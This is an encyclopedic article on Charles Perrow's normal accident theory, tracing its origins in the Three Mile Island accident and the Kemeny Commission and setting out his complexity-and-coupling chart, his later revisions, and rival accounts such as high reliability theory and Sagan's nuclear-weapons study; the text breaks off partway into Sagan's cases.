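# Charles Perrow's normal accident theory and its origins in Three Mile Island

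## The accident at Three Mile Island and how Perrow came to study it

Normal accident theory, in the sociology of organisations, holds that no amount of care will prevent every serious accident in certain technical systems, because their parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators can fully foresee. The American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) first made the argument in a 1979 paper on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He developed it in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which covers systems from nuclear power to marine transport. A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. It is "normal" in the sense that the possibility is built into the system, even if such accidents are rare.

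### The reactor and the events of 28 March 1979

The accident happened in Unit 2, one of two reactors at Three Mile Island. Babcock and Wilcox had designed this pressurised water reactor, and the utility Metropolitan Edison ran it. In a reactor of this type, two separate loops of water carry heat away from the core. Water in the primary loop flows past the uranium fuel under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, then passes through steam generators, where it heats the water in the secondary loop. The secondary water turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank on the primary loop, the pressuriser, holds a cushion of steam above water to keep the pressure steady. The pilot-operated relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure climbs too high. The core still needs water after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel.

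The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reconstructed the sequence of events in detail. At about 4 a.m. the main feedwater pumps, which supply the secondary loop, stopped. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow wrote that the cause was probably a faulty check valve that let water into the condensate polisher, a unit that cleans the secondary water. Within about ten seconds the turbine and the reactor had shut down automatically and the relief valve had opened to let off the rising pressure.

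The backup feedwater pumps started as designed, but two closed valves on the backup lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators. Workers had closed the valves for a routine test and had not reopened them. An operator found and opened them about eight minutes into the accident.

By then the plant had a worse problem, because the relief valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping from the primary loop. The valve should have closed after about 13 seconds, once the pressure had dropped. The control panel had a light for this valve, which the plant had added after an earlier failure, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a command to open. When the command ceased, the light went out, and the operators believed the valve was shut.

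Two minutes in, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor when it loses coolant. The operators now had to judge whether the core had enough water, but no instrument measured that directly. The vessel around the core is always full in normal operation, as the NRC explains, so the designers had seen no need for a gauge. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Normally, a high level there meant that the core was well covered. But a valve at the top of the pressurizer was open and steam was forming elsewhere in the loop, so water was moving up into the pressurizer while the system as a whole was losing it.

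The operators had learned in training to fear a pressurizer completely full of water, a condition they called "going solid". A full pressurizer has no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure, so a surge may damage the pipework. About four and a half minutes into the accident, they therefore shut down one injection pump and sharply cut the flow from another, which reduced the supply of water to a reactor that was already leaking.

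The large pumps that circulate the primary coolant began to shake as steam mixed with the water. Operators switched off two of them at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41. With no forced flow and too little water being injected, the water level in the vessel fell below the top of the fuel, and the core overheated. At 6:22 the staff closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line as the relief valve, which ended a leak that had lasted more than two hours. By one account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested this. Steady cooling of the core resumed at about eight that evening.

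Nobody at the plant knew how badly the core was damaged, and the extent of the damage remained unknown for years. In a history for Idaho National Laboratory, Winston (2022) recounts that the first views of the core came after roughly three years of cleanup and showed far more damage than experts had expected. Later investigations concluded that at least 45 per cent of the core had melted and that nearly 19 tonnes of material had moved to the bottom of the vessel (Rempe, Farmer and colleagues, 2012). Perrow's 1981 article had described the core as damaged but not melted, so he had underestimated the damage.

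The harm outside the plant was small. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. It reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

### The Kemeny Commission and the Essex report

In its October 1979 report, the Commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event a minor incident, and named inappropriate action by the operators and their supervisors as the major cause of the serious accident. It judged that the operators should have known they were losing coolant, and that for hours they overlooked the danger of uncovering the core.

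However, the report also faulted the operators' training, the clarity of their procedures, the design of the control room and the failure of several organisations to learn from earlier incidents. It held the utility, the equipment suppliers and the NRC responsible for these shortcomings, and concluded that with so many of them, an accident like this was bound to happen eventually. By this reasoning, the accident was inevitable only if the shortcomings went uncorrected.

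The Essex Corporation, a consulting firm that examined the same events for the NRC, accepted that people had made errors. But it concluded, in a passage that Perrow quotes, that the errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" and stemmed from inadequate equipment design, presentation of information, emergency procedures and training. The Commission's report includes many of the same problems, but the Commission treated them as contributing to what was still the operators' failure, while Essex treated them as the explanation for it.

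Babcock and Wilcox flatly blamed the operators, and the British energy secretary spoke of "stupid errors". The NRC now attributes the accident to an unranked combination of equipment malfunctions, design-related problems and worker errors.

### An outsider's commission

Perrow came to this argument with no background in reactors or safety. In 1979 he was a professor at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, and he had studied hospitals, juvenile correctional institutions, industrial firms and farm workers' movements. According to a profile in IEEE Spectrum, he had never thought about industrial accidents when the Commission asked for his help, but he agreed. Accident inquiries of the time usually looked for a faulty machine or a careless operator, and neither seemed a matter for sociologists. Perrow recalled that as he read the reports from the plant he "began to see that the problem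 went much deeper".

Perrow was a consultant to the Commission, though some accounts call him a member. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists the work among his consultancies, as a background paper titled "TMI--A Normal Accident". The sociologist Cora Marrett was a member, and her article *Accident analysis* (1981) appeared in the same volume of the journal *Society* as Perrow's. Perrow reworked his background paper for three publications in the next few years, and a National Science Foundation grant for 1980 to 1982 let him extend the inquiry to other high-risk systems. He had found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and he tried to supply one in his 1984 book.

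### What owners prefer to call an accident

Perrow opens his 1981 article in *Society* by rejecting the Commission's hopeful premise. He writes that the accident "was not a preventable one" and that others like it will happen even in the best plants. Before arguing this from the events, he asks why nobody in the industry had a name for such accidents, and he compares the normal accident with three categories he thinks owners and managers prefer.

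A "unique" accident is a freak event, such as an earthquake that brings down a building or simultaneous heart attacks in a pilot and co-pilot. No reasonable precaution would have helped, so nobody is liable, and the event is too rare for anyone to need to fear a repetition. Perrow thinks this is the most attractive label for owners, and he suspects that they stretch it. He mentions a bomber that crashed two miles short of a nuclear plant in Michigan. Pilots from the nearby base had standing warnings not to fly near the plant but routinely did, so it is hard to call a collision unforeseeable.

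When an accident can't plausibly be called "unique", the next choice is to call it "discrete", meaning that one component broke or one person erred, and the backup systems responded as intended. Somebody may be liable, but only to a limited degree, and the label reassuringly implies that a repair will leave the system safer than before. Babcock and Wilcox made this argument at a press conference two months after Three Mile Island, saying that one valve had failed and the operators had not applied the plant's planned remedy for that failure.

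A "calculated risk" is an accident whose possibility the owners knew about and accepted. Owners avoid this description because it is the most damaging, since it makes someone plainly responsible. Perrow's example from the nuclear industry is a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which spared existing plants the cost of fitting a backup system for emergency shutdown. He concedes that the category is untidy, because every known risk is in some sense calculated and no unknown risk can be.

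Admitting that an accident was normal would be worse for an owner than any of these, because it would mean conceding liability and conceding that the same thing may happen again even after every repair. This argument explains why a firm might resist Perrow's category, and the Babcock and Wilcox press conference fits it well. But a company with an interest in calling an accident discrete may still be right, so whether the category is correct depends on what happened in the plant.

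### The four marks of a normal accident

Perrow gives the normal accident four characteristics and finds each of them at Three Mile Island.

The warnings make sense only in retrospect. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, which made readings from its drain pipe unreliable, so it was easy to discount one that should have shown the valve was open. The condensate polishers had already been involved in two shutdowns. During the accident, so many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off. Early that afternoon, hydrogen from the overheated fuel burned inside the containment building and caused a pressure spike that set off a safety system. "We kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument malfunction," an operator testified. Instruments had been malfunctioning, so the guess was reasonable. Perrow extends the point to warnings from outside the plant, including an accident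 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and an analysis by the engineer Carlyle Michelson. He believes these were lost among more paperwork than anyone could have absorbed. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year.

This is a strong account of why people miss signals, but weaker proof that they had to miss them. Perrow himself reports that a Senate investigation found at least one person who had interpreted the pressure spike correctly on the day of the accident.

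A normal accident also involves several failures of design and equipment. Besides the relief valve and its misleading light, Perrow lists a jammed computer printer that at one point ran an hour and a half behind events, a faulty level indicator on a waste tank, and leaks in the venting system that let radioactive gas escape. He adds that the steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other makers' designs, so the staff had very little time to recover from a loss of feedwater. In a later encyclopedia entry with the same title as his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow cut the list of essential failures to four.

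Perrow expects to find equipment in this condition in any large plant on an ordinary day, and on most days it causes no accident. He therefore does not take the inventory as evidence that the utility was unusually bad. Even ammonia plants, a mature technology, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months, and he thinks the nuclear industry is more careful than most.

Most of the operators' errors could be recognized as errors only after the logic of the accident had become clear. Perrow allows that some mistakes, such as leaving the two backup valves closed, were plain from the start. But the staff testified that a plant with one or two thousand valves will usually have one or two in the wrong position, and Perrow doubts that more training would change that.

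Perrow disagrees outright with the Commission about the most important case, the operators' decision to cut back the injection. The operators saw low pressure in the reactor and a high, rising level in the pressurizer, a combination that even a Babcock and Wilcox official called "a mysterious performance". They had no gauge for the core and no sign of an open valve. They knew that a solid pressurizer was dangerous, and some of the manufacturer's own experts shared that fear so strongly that they had held up a proposed warning against cutting the injection too soon. One commissioner said at the hearings that operators must decide about the injection before they can know which kind of coolant loss they face. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox told its customers to keep the injection running. Perrow reports that this instruction proved dangerous at another plant within months and that the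 rule was then changed back towards the old one.

He calls such actions "retrospective errors" and argues that the way inquiries work exaggerates their number. When an operator departs from the manual and succeeds, no one notices and the manual stays as it is, but a departure that fails is investigated. In the book he writes, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a sentence quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the blog *Understanding Society*.

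Both sides agree that cutting the injection turned a leak into a ruined core. They disagree about whether competent people with the same training and the same panel would have done better. Perrow's view that they would not have is more convincing, at least for the first minutes, since the Davis-Besse operators had reacted to similar readings in the same way. His case is weaker for later in the morning. The low pressure persisted, the coolant pumps shook, and the computer recorded 285 degrees Fahrenheit in the pipe beyond the relief valve, where the operators had read 230. Perrow suggests that they misread the figure because the true one did not fit the accident they believed they were having. He may well be right, but they still had more than two hours in which closing one valve would have stopped the leak.

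The Essex report supports Perrow only in part, because it clears the operators by pointing to things that engineers can change. A light wired to the valve's real position, or a gauge for the water over the core, would have prevented two of the misunderstandings central to the accident. Perrow answers that additions bring their own complications, and cites a manufacturer's official who was reluctant to install a core gauge for that reason. His broader argument is that the next accident will combine different failures.

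That reply depends on the last of the four marks, "negative synergy", in which failures together do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In tightly coupled systems, Perrow writes, minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand. The plant could have survived either a stuck relief valve or a poor indicator light alone. Together they produced a hidden leak, and the resulting pressurizer reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water.

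A later episode shows the same pattern. The staff did not trust the normal backup method for cooling the reactor because it ran through equipment that was prone to leaks. A supervisor also wanted to save water in case he needed it for the core, so he vented radioactive gas. He telephoned civil defence to warn them, but they thought he said that the island was being evacuated.

Operators could not rehearse for this, because their training covered what the industry calls design-basis accidents, in which one major thing goes wrong and a backup exists for it. Perrow thought this limit was reasonable because multiple failures can combine in nearly endless ways. He concluded that better training, warnings and equipment would reduce discrete accidents but not normal ones. He counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about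 16 more within five years. His forecast is hard to score because he did not define a near accident, but the NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

Perrow also uses terms less precisely in the article than in the theory that grew out of it. He writes that normal accidents occur where the parts of a system are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though the two phrases meant the same thing. His own examples show that they differ. Steam generators that boil dry in two minutes leave operators short of time, however well they understand what is happening. A pressurizer level that rises while the core loses water would confuse them even if they had plenty of time. In his 1984 book, Perrow treats the two as separate properties and considers what happens in systems that have both.

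## Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged edition 1999) begins with a story about a candidate on the morning of a job interview. Someone has left a glass coffee pot on the burner, and it has cracked. The candidate finds another pot, drinks the coffee late and rushes out, leaving the car and apartment keys inside. A friend has borrowed the spare apartment key. The neighbour's car is unavailable because its generator has failed. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, and their usual passengers have taken all the taxis. The candidate misses the interview.

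Perrow then asks what caused this. Forgetting the keys was a human error, the generator was an equipment failure, and the labour dispute came from outside. One could also blame a door that locks itself, or the habit of allowing just enough time. Perrow rejects all these answers because each failure was trivial and had a backup, and the trouble came from the way the failures combined. He groups the things that can fail in any system under six headings, abbreviated to DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment.

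Perrow puts no figures on the story, but some invented ones show how much a hidden connection matters. If the neighbour's car, the bus and the taxi each fail one time in 20, independently, all three fail together one time in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if taxis are unavailable nine times in ten when the buses stop, the chance of losing all three becomes 1/20 × 1/20 × 9/10, or about 1 in 444, which is 18 times as high. The taxi may still fail only one time in 20 overall, as long as most of its failures fall on days without buses, so checking each backup separately would not reveal the problem.

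### Incidents, accidents and system accidents

Perrow considers many breakdowns too small to count as accidents. He divides a system into four levels. A valve is a part. Parts that work together, as in a steam generator, form a unit. Several units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop with its pumps and pipes, and one or two dozen subsystems make up the whole plant. If the damage stays within a part or unit, the event is an incident, even when the plant has to shut down. If it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system, it is an accident. Safety devices often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, so an incident may become an accident when one of them fails.

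Perrow then divides accidents by how their failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow "an anticipated sequence". A system (or normal) accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both kinds start with something small, and either can be deadly. The two differ in whether the designers and properly trained operators could have expected the failures to affect one another as they did.

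That test leaves room for dispute. Michelson's analysis, one of the warnings that Perrow thought were lost in the paperwork, reached the NRC 16 months before the Three Mile Island accident and described much of the sequence of events. Michelson had therefore anticipated the interaction, although the people in the control room had not.

The distinction applies to events, so a plant prone to system accidents can also have component failure accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a sheet of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow counts this as a component failure accident in a complex, tightly coupled plant. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the roughly 3,000 event reports that American nuclear plants filed each year described incidents, and the rest accidents. He thought perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the accidents were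 system accidents, which works out at 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

### Complex and linear interactions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it is part of the expected order of production or if people can plainly see it. For example, a crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows what will happen next, though nobody planned it. Complex interactions are unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected, and people either cannot see them or cannot quickly understand them.

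Perrow illustrates this with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into that room, thinned in the heat, and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The water the crew sprayed on the fire spread the oil. Later, trained firefighters opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three supposedly empty gas tanks stored behind the door had burst in the heat, but the firefighters believed the oil was still producing explosive gas and retreated.

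Nobody had designed a connection between the oil tank and the engine room. They were simply close together, and proximity is one of the marks by which Perrow recognises a complex system:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Equipment packed close together | Equipment spread out |
| Components that serve several functions, so one failure has several effects (common-mode connections) | Components with one dedicated function |
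| Subsystems that depend on one another | Subsystems kept apart |
| Few possible substitutes for people or materials | Easy substitution |
| Many feedback loops, some unintended | Few feedback loops |
| Controls that affect one another | Separate controls, each with one purpose |
| Readings that operators must interpret | Direct readings |
| Processes that people only partly understand | Processes that people understand well |

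Designers often accept these features because they save money. A heat exchanger can save fuel by carrying waste heat from one chemical process to another, but if it breaks, both processes go wrong and the operators see a mixture of symptoms from the two. Perrow finds such problems most often where a plant transforms its materials, as in chemical reactions, and less often where workers assemble parts. People may know from experience that a transformation works without fully understanding why.

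Sophisticated technology does not make a system complex in this sense. Perrow calls the production of fighter planes linear and a university complex. The difference is one of degree. Linear interactions predominate in all systems, and Perrow suggests that they may make up 90 per cent of the interactions in a complex system and 99 per cent in a linear one.

### Tight coupling and the chart

Coupling concerns how much room a system leaves for delay and improvisation. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must therefore provide the buffers, backups and substitutes in advance. A loosely coupled system tolerates delays and changes of order, and its staff can often find a substitute on the spot.

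Even tight coupling leaves some room for improvisation. Perrow notes that the staff at Three Mile Island kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. He also thinks that designers of loosely coupled systems can become complacent, counting on improvisation and leaving out obvious safety devices.

Since the two properties vary separately, Perrow plots systems on a chart with complexity along one side and coupling along the other. These are some of his placements:

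| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways, power grids, marine transport, airways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, genetic engineering |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most other manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining, welfare agencies |

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) explains several of the placements. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it, because one failure brings on the next. A university has many unexpected interactions and even values them, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The line is also loosely coupled, because a manufacturer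 can store half-finished goods or buy a component elsewhere. A nuclear plant has neither the predictable interactions nor the loose coupling of an assembly line. Operators infer the state of the core from indirect readings, and the fuel keeps producing heat while they work out what is happening.

Perrow placed these systems on the chart by judgement, without measuring either property. Some placements are debatable. Assembly lines seem more tightly coupled than the chart shows, because a stopped station soon holds up the stations after it. He put marine transport on the linear side, even though the tanker fire is one of his best examples of complexity.

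Systems can also move across the chart. Separation rules and narrow routes for aircraft loosened the coupling in air traffic control, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable therefore applies to a system only while it is both complex and tightly coupled.

### From imperfect parts to inevitable accidents

Perrow had already argued in 1981 that a large plant has a few faults on any ordinary day. Designers protect against single failures and the combinations they think of, but they cannot think of every combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 166 million possible sets of three. Most would do no harm, but in a complex system some would, and Perrow argues that nobody can identify all the harmful ones beforehand.

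When a harmful combination does occur, it is usually, in Perrow's words, "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". Operators choose a plausible explanation and act on it. If the first few readings fit, they forget that the explanation was a guess, and later readings that contradict it puzzle them instead of informing them. Tight coupling gives them less time to discover the mistake than loose coupling might, because the disturbance spreads while they are still acting on the wrong explanation, and their actions may make it worse.

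Perrow argues that adding safety devices can cause accidents. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers were adding components to prevent common-mode failures, and that the added complexity produced more such failures. The zirconium sheet that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor was a safety device that an advisory committee had insisted on adding. On one of the Ranger probes to the Moon, a short circuit in a testing device drained the power supplies. These cases show that protective equipment can cause accidents, but not that it causes more than it prevents. Perrow accepts that better training, design and quality control make system accidents less frequent, but he denies that these measures can prevent them all.

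Perrow's term "normal" is "not a statement of frequency", so such accidents can be rare at any one plant. But one becomes likely somewhere if enough plants run for long enough. If each reactor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a system accident every year, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

But the same calculation works for any accident whose probability is above zero, including one caused by carelessness. Perrow's thesis is distinctive because it claims that complex and tightly coupled systems remain at risk even when everyone has done their work well. He gives good reasons to believe this risk exists, but they do not show whether it is large enough to rule a technology out or small enough to accept.

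In 1984, the nuclear industry had too little operating experience to settle whether serious accidents were inevitable. Perrow pointed out that by the time of Three Mile Island it had accumulated about 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Fewer than 35 of these came from reactors as large as the one that failed. He concluded that there had been few serious accidents because there had been little time for them to happen.

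### Central control or local discretion

Perrow thinks that changing how a plant is organised cannot make up for the limits of engineering, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of management. Tightly coupled plants need central control, since events move too fast for discussion and an operator who departs from the planned sequence may upset other parts of the plant. But when small failures combine in a way that no manual describes, the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is happening, so complex plants need to give their operators discretion.

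Most systems on the chart do not have this conflict. A dam can have central control because its failures are predictable enough for managers to write the rules in advance. A university can leave decisions to its departments because it has time to correct their mistakes, and an assembly line can be run either way. Operators at a nuclear plant must obey procedures at once and also recognise when the procedures are wrong. Perrow writes that "we could not find a way to have both".

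In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow adds that managers and designers tend to favour central control, so risky systems are usually too centralised. A redesign could reduce the conflict but would make the system somewhat less efficient. The Canadian CANDU reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Perrow also feared that a society determined to run such plants safely might accept highly authoritarian organisations to do so.

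The dilemma is less firmly established than the argument about unforeseen interactions. Perrow admitted he did not know enough about chemical plants to say how costly the conflict was there, though he expected it to be expensive and continuous. He had seen chemical plant operators override automatic controls and shut down parts of a plant by hand, which suggests that some organisations can at least move between the two kinds of control.

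### Which technologies to give up

Perrow draws another chart to decide what society should do about risky technologies. It compares each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of replacing it. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because he rates their catastrophic potential as very high and the alternatives as affordable. He would restrict genetic engineering and some marine transport, which he thinks society can hardly do without but could make safer with considerable effort. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

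Perrow bases these recommendations on the potential for catastrophe as well as on complexity and coupling. He would keep chemical plants, for example, even though they share the most dangerous cell of the first chart with nuclear plants. His measure of catastrophe includes component failure accidents and depends on who would be hurt. He distinguishes operators, passengers and other users, bystanders, and future generations. Groups later in this list have less choice about the risk and usually get less in return for it. In his ranking, deaths among operators do not count, and an accident counts as a catastrophe once it kills about 100 passengers. He estimates that accidents at nuclear plants could harm thousands or millions of bystanders and their descendants.

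He defends this weighting against risk assessors who only add up expected deaths. Their method counts fifty deaths in traffic accidents across a state the same as fifty deaths in a town of 100 people, but the second event also destroys a community.

Perrow called the ranking "impressionistic". A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* found his treatment of the economics vague. Perrow wrote that giving up nuclear power would bring serious economic dislocation, but that this might be better than contaminating a populated area. The review also criticised him for leaving routine pollution out of his count of victims. The omission matters a great deal when comparing nuclear power with coal, because burning coal does much of its harm during normal operation.

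### What Perrow revised

Four disasters after the book appeared seemed to confirm Perrow's argument. In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. A reviewer for *Technology Review* wrote in 2000 that these events had borne out Perrow's warnings perfectly.

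Perrow disagreed. He reviewed the four disasters in the afterword to the 1999 edition, and in *Accidents, Normal* he states that none of them was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, he argues, and every one of the disasters was avoidable. They had been the best-known apparent confirmations of his theory, but on this account they do not support it.

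Bhopal led Perrow to argue that catastrophes are rare because they require a combination of a large release, an unfavourable wind or a spark, and many people nearby who have no warning. He estimated that Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, yet hundreds of plants with similar potential had operated for decades. A vapour cloud large enough to destroy a Florida suburb formed at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The 1974 explosion that devastated a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there. The American government counted 17 releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal, but none met the other conditions.

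Those 17 escapes are only mildly reassuring. Even if each release had had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, a run of 17 without one would happen about one time in six. Perrow suspects the good record helps explain why those in power keep building such plants.

Perrow also gave more weight to the interests of the people who run these systems. In a pure system accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong, but pressure to produce more, faster, creates more small failures and so more chances for them to combine. Petrochemical companies, for example, were handing their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors with less experienced and worse-paid staff, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety figures. The political scientist Scott Sagan's study of nuclear weapons persuaded Perrow that he should have said more about how groups within an organisation put their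 own interests ahead of safety.

Interests can also distort the evidence. Perrow reports in his afterword that his student Leo Tasca compared official investigations of four ship collisions with the court records. In all four, the investigators had neglected or ignored the facts that would have made the owners liable. Perrow had used one of the cases in his book, though with some scepticism about the official version.

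The 1999 edition appeared a few weeks before the change to the year 2000. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that the change would make them fail. In a postscript quoted by *Technology Review*, Perrow predicted that the event would "permit a kind of test of the robustness of societies". Cash machines, credit card systems and power plants did suffer failures, but these stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal*, he gives repairs made beforehand much of the credit for this, so the event was not a clean test of robustness. But he also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

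Perrow limited the theory to single systems that are "hard-wired", such as a nuclear plant, an aircraft or part of the world's financial transactions. The links between such systems may be loose, and people may improvise ways around a failure. He compared these links to a web with many overlapping paths rather than a fixed grid.

Perrow's view of nuclear power softened slightly. In 2001 he allowed that engineers might eventually make the plants highly reliable, as they had with other systems that began as complex and tightly coupled. He still wanted some risky plants closed, and others made smaller, moved away from cities or divided into parts that depended less on each other. He pointed out that there was no engineering reason to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could set them off.

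## Rival explanations and Perrow's replies

Perrow's critics have offered three main alternatives to his theory. One group studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, and concluded that good organisation can achieve more than he allowed. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins emphasises management failures. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her fellow safety engineers accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but believe that better design can deal with the problems he identified. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments of such debates have hardly changed, and takes this as a sign of unresolved issues.

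### High reliability theory

High reliability theory began at the University of California, Berkeley, two or three years after Perrow's book appeared. Its founders were the political scientist Todd La Porte, a former Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, originally a physicist; Karlene Roberts, who studied organisational behaviour; and Paul Schulman, a professor of public administration. According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), the existing literature implied that organisations under heavy demands would eventually fail. Some were performing far better than expected, so the group decided to study normal operations instead of accidents.

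The researchers chose the federal air traffic control system, the power generation and grid departments of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in peacetime, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. Later they added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Over three years, they joined the carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft.

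The group found people who knew their technology thoroughly, put safety first and kept looking for problems. According to Bourrier, the group was most struck by their habit of doubting that existing policies and practices would be enough. These organisations also relied on redundancy, meaning backup parts or people who take over when the first ones fail. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with the group, added that such organisations cannot risk learning by trial and error, so they learn from simulations, stories and other people's accidents instead.

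The most important finding for Perrow's theory was that some organisations change their structure of authority with the pace of work. In the organisations that La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini described, orders pass down the ranks in quiet periods and people follow written procedures. When the tempo rises, decisions move to whoever has the relevant skill, regardless of rank, and the hierarchy returns when the pressure eases. Everyone also has a rehearsed role for emergencies that the organisation has foreseen. Weick thought this worked because shared training gives people the same assumptions, so they usually act in compatible ways without waiting for orders.

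This directly addresses Perrow's dilemma, since he had found no way to combine central control with local discretion, but it may not work in other settings. In the 2009 article *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues examine the group's best-known example, the rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. The rule only lets the sailor stop a landing, which is almost always safe because a carrier usually operates where there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and neither the pilot nor the controller had enough information to prevent it. The operators at Three Mile Island were in an even harder position, because they believed that too much water was dangerous as well as too little, and had no action that was safe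 in every case.

Leveson and colleagues also deny that the organisations in the study were the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Consolini wrote that their organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", whereas Perrow was concerned with systems that people do not fully understand. Perrow's own chart partly supports the objection. It rates airways and power grids as tightly coupled but linear, so their good records do not contradict his theory.

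Diablo Canyon is a harder case for this reply because a nuclear plant belongs in the most dangerous cell of Perrow's chart. The critics leave it off their list of the organisations studied. But one plant's record can't decide the matter. A reactor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a system accident each year would still have a 97 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one.

The group's choice of cases also limits its conclusions. It picked organisations that already seemed highly reliable and did not compare them with less successful ones, so nobody can tell which of their practices produced the good records. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any hazardous organisation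 passes this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

Some of the group anticipated the problem. Rochlin worried that "high reliability" sounded like an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Under the more modest term, the studies describe practices that probably reduce accidents, which Perrow never denied.

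Other organisations may find the practices hard to copy. Peacetime carriers and air traffic controllers have little reason to trade safety against another goal, but a chemical company or a space agency constantly does. Before the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station, regardless of what managers were saying about safety. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high reliability organisation, which is consistent but means the theory covers fewer organisations.

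### Sagan's test and the trouble with backups

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Bourrier credits with launching the debate, examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system to see whether normal accident theory or high reliability theory explained them better. The system should have suited high reliability theory, because it had strict discipline, an obvious reason to put safety first, and no history of accidental nuclear detonation.

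One of Sagan's cases dates from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that sent pilots to their aircraft for war. Interceptors with nuclear weapons were getting ready to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

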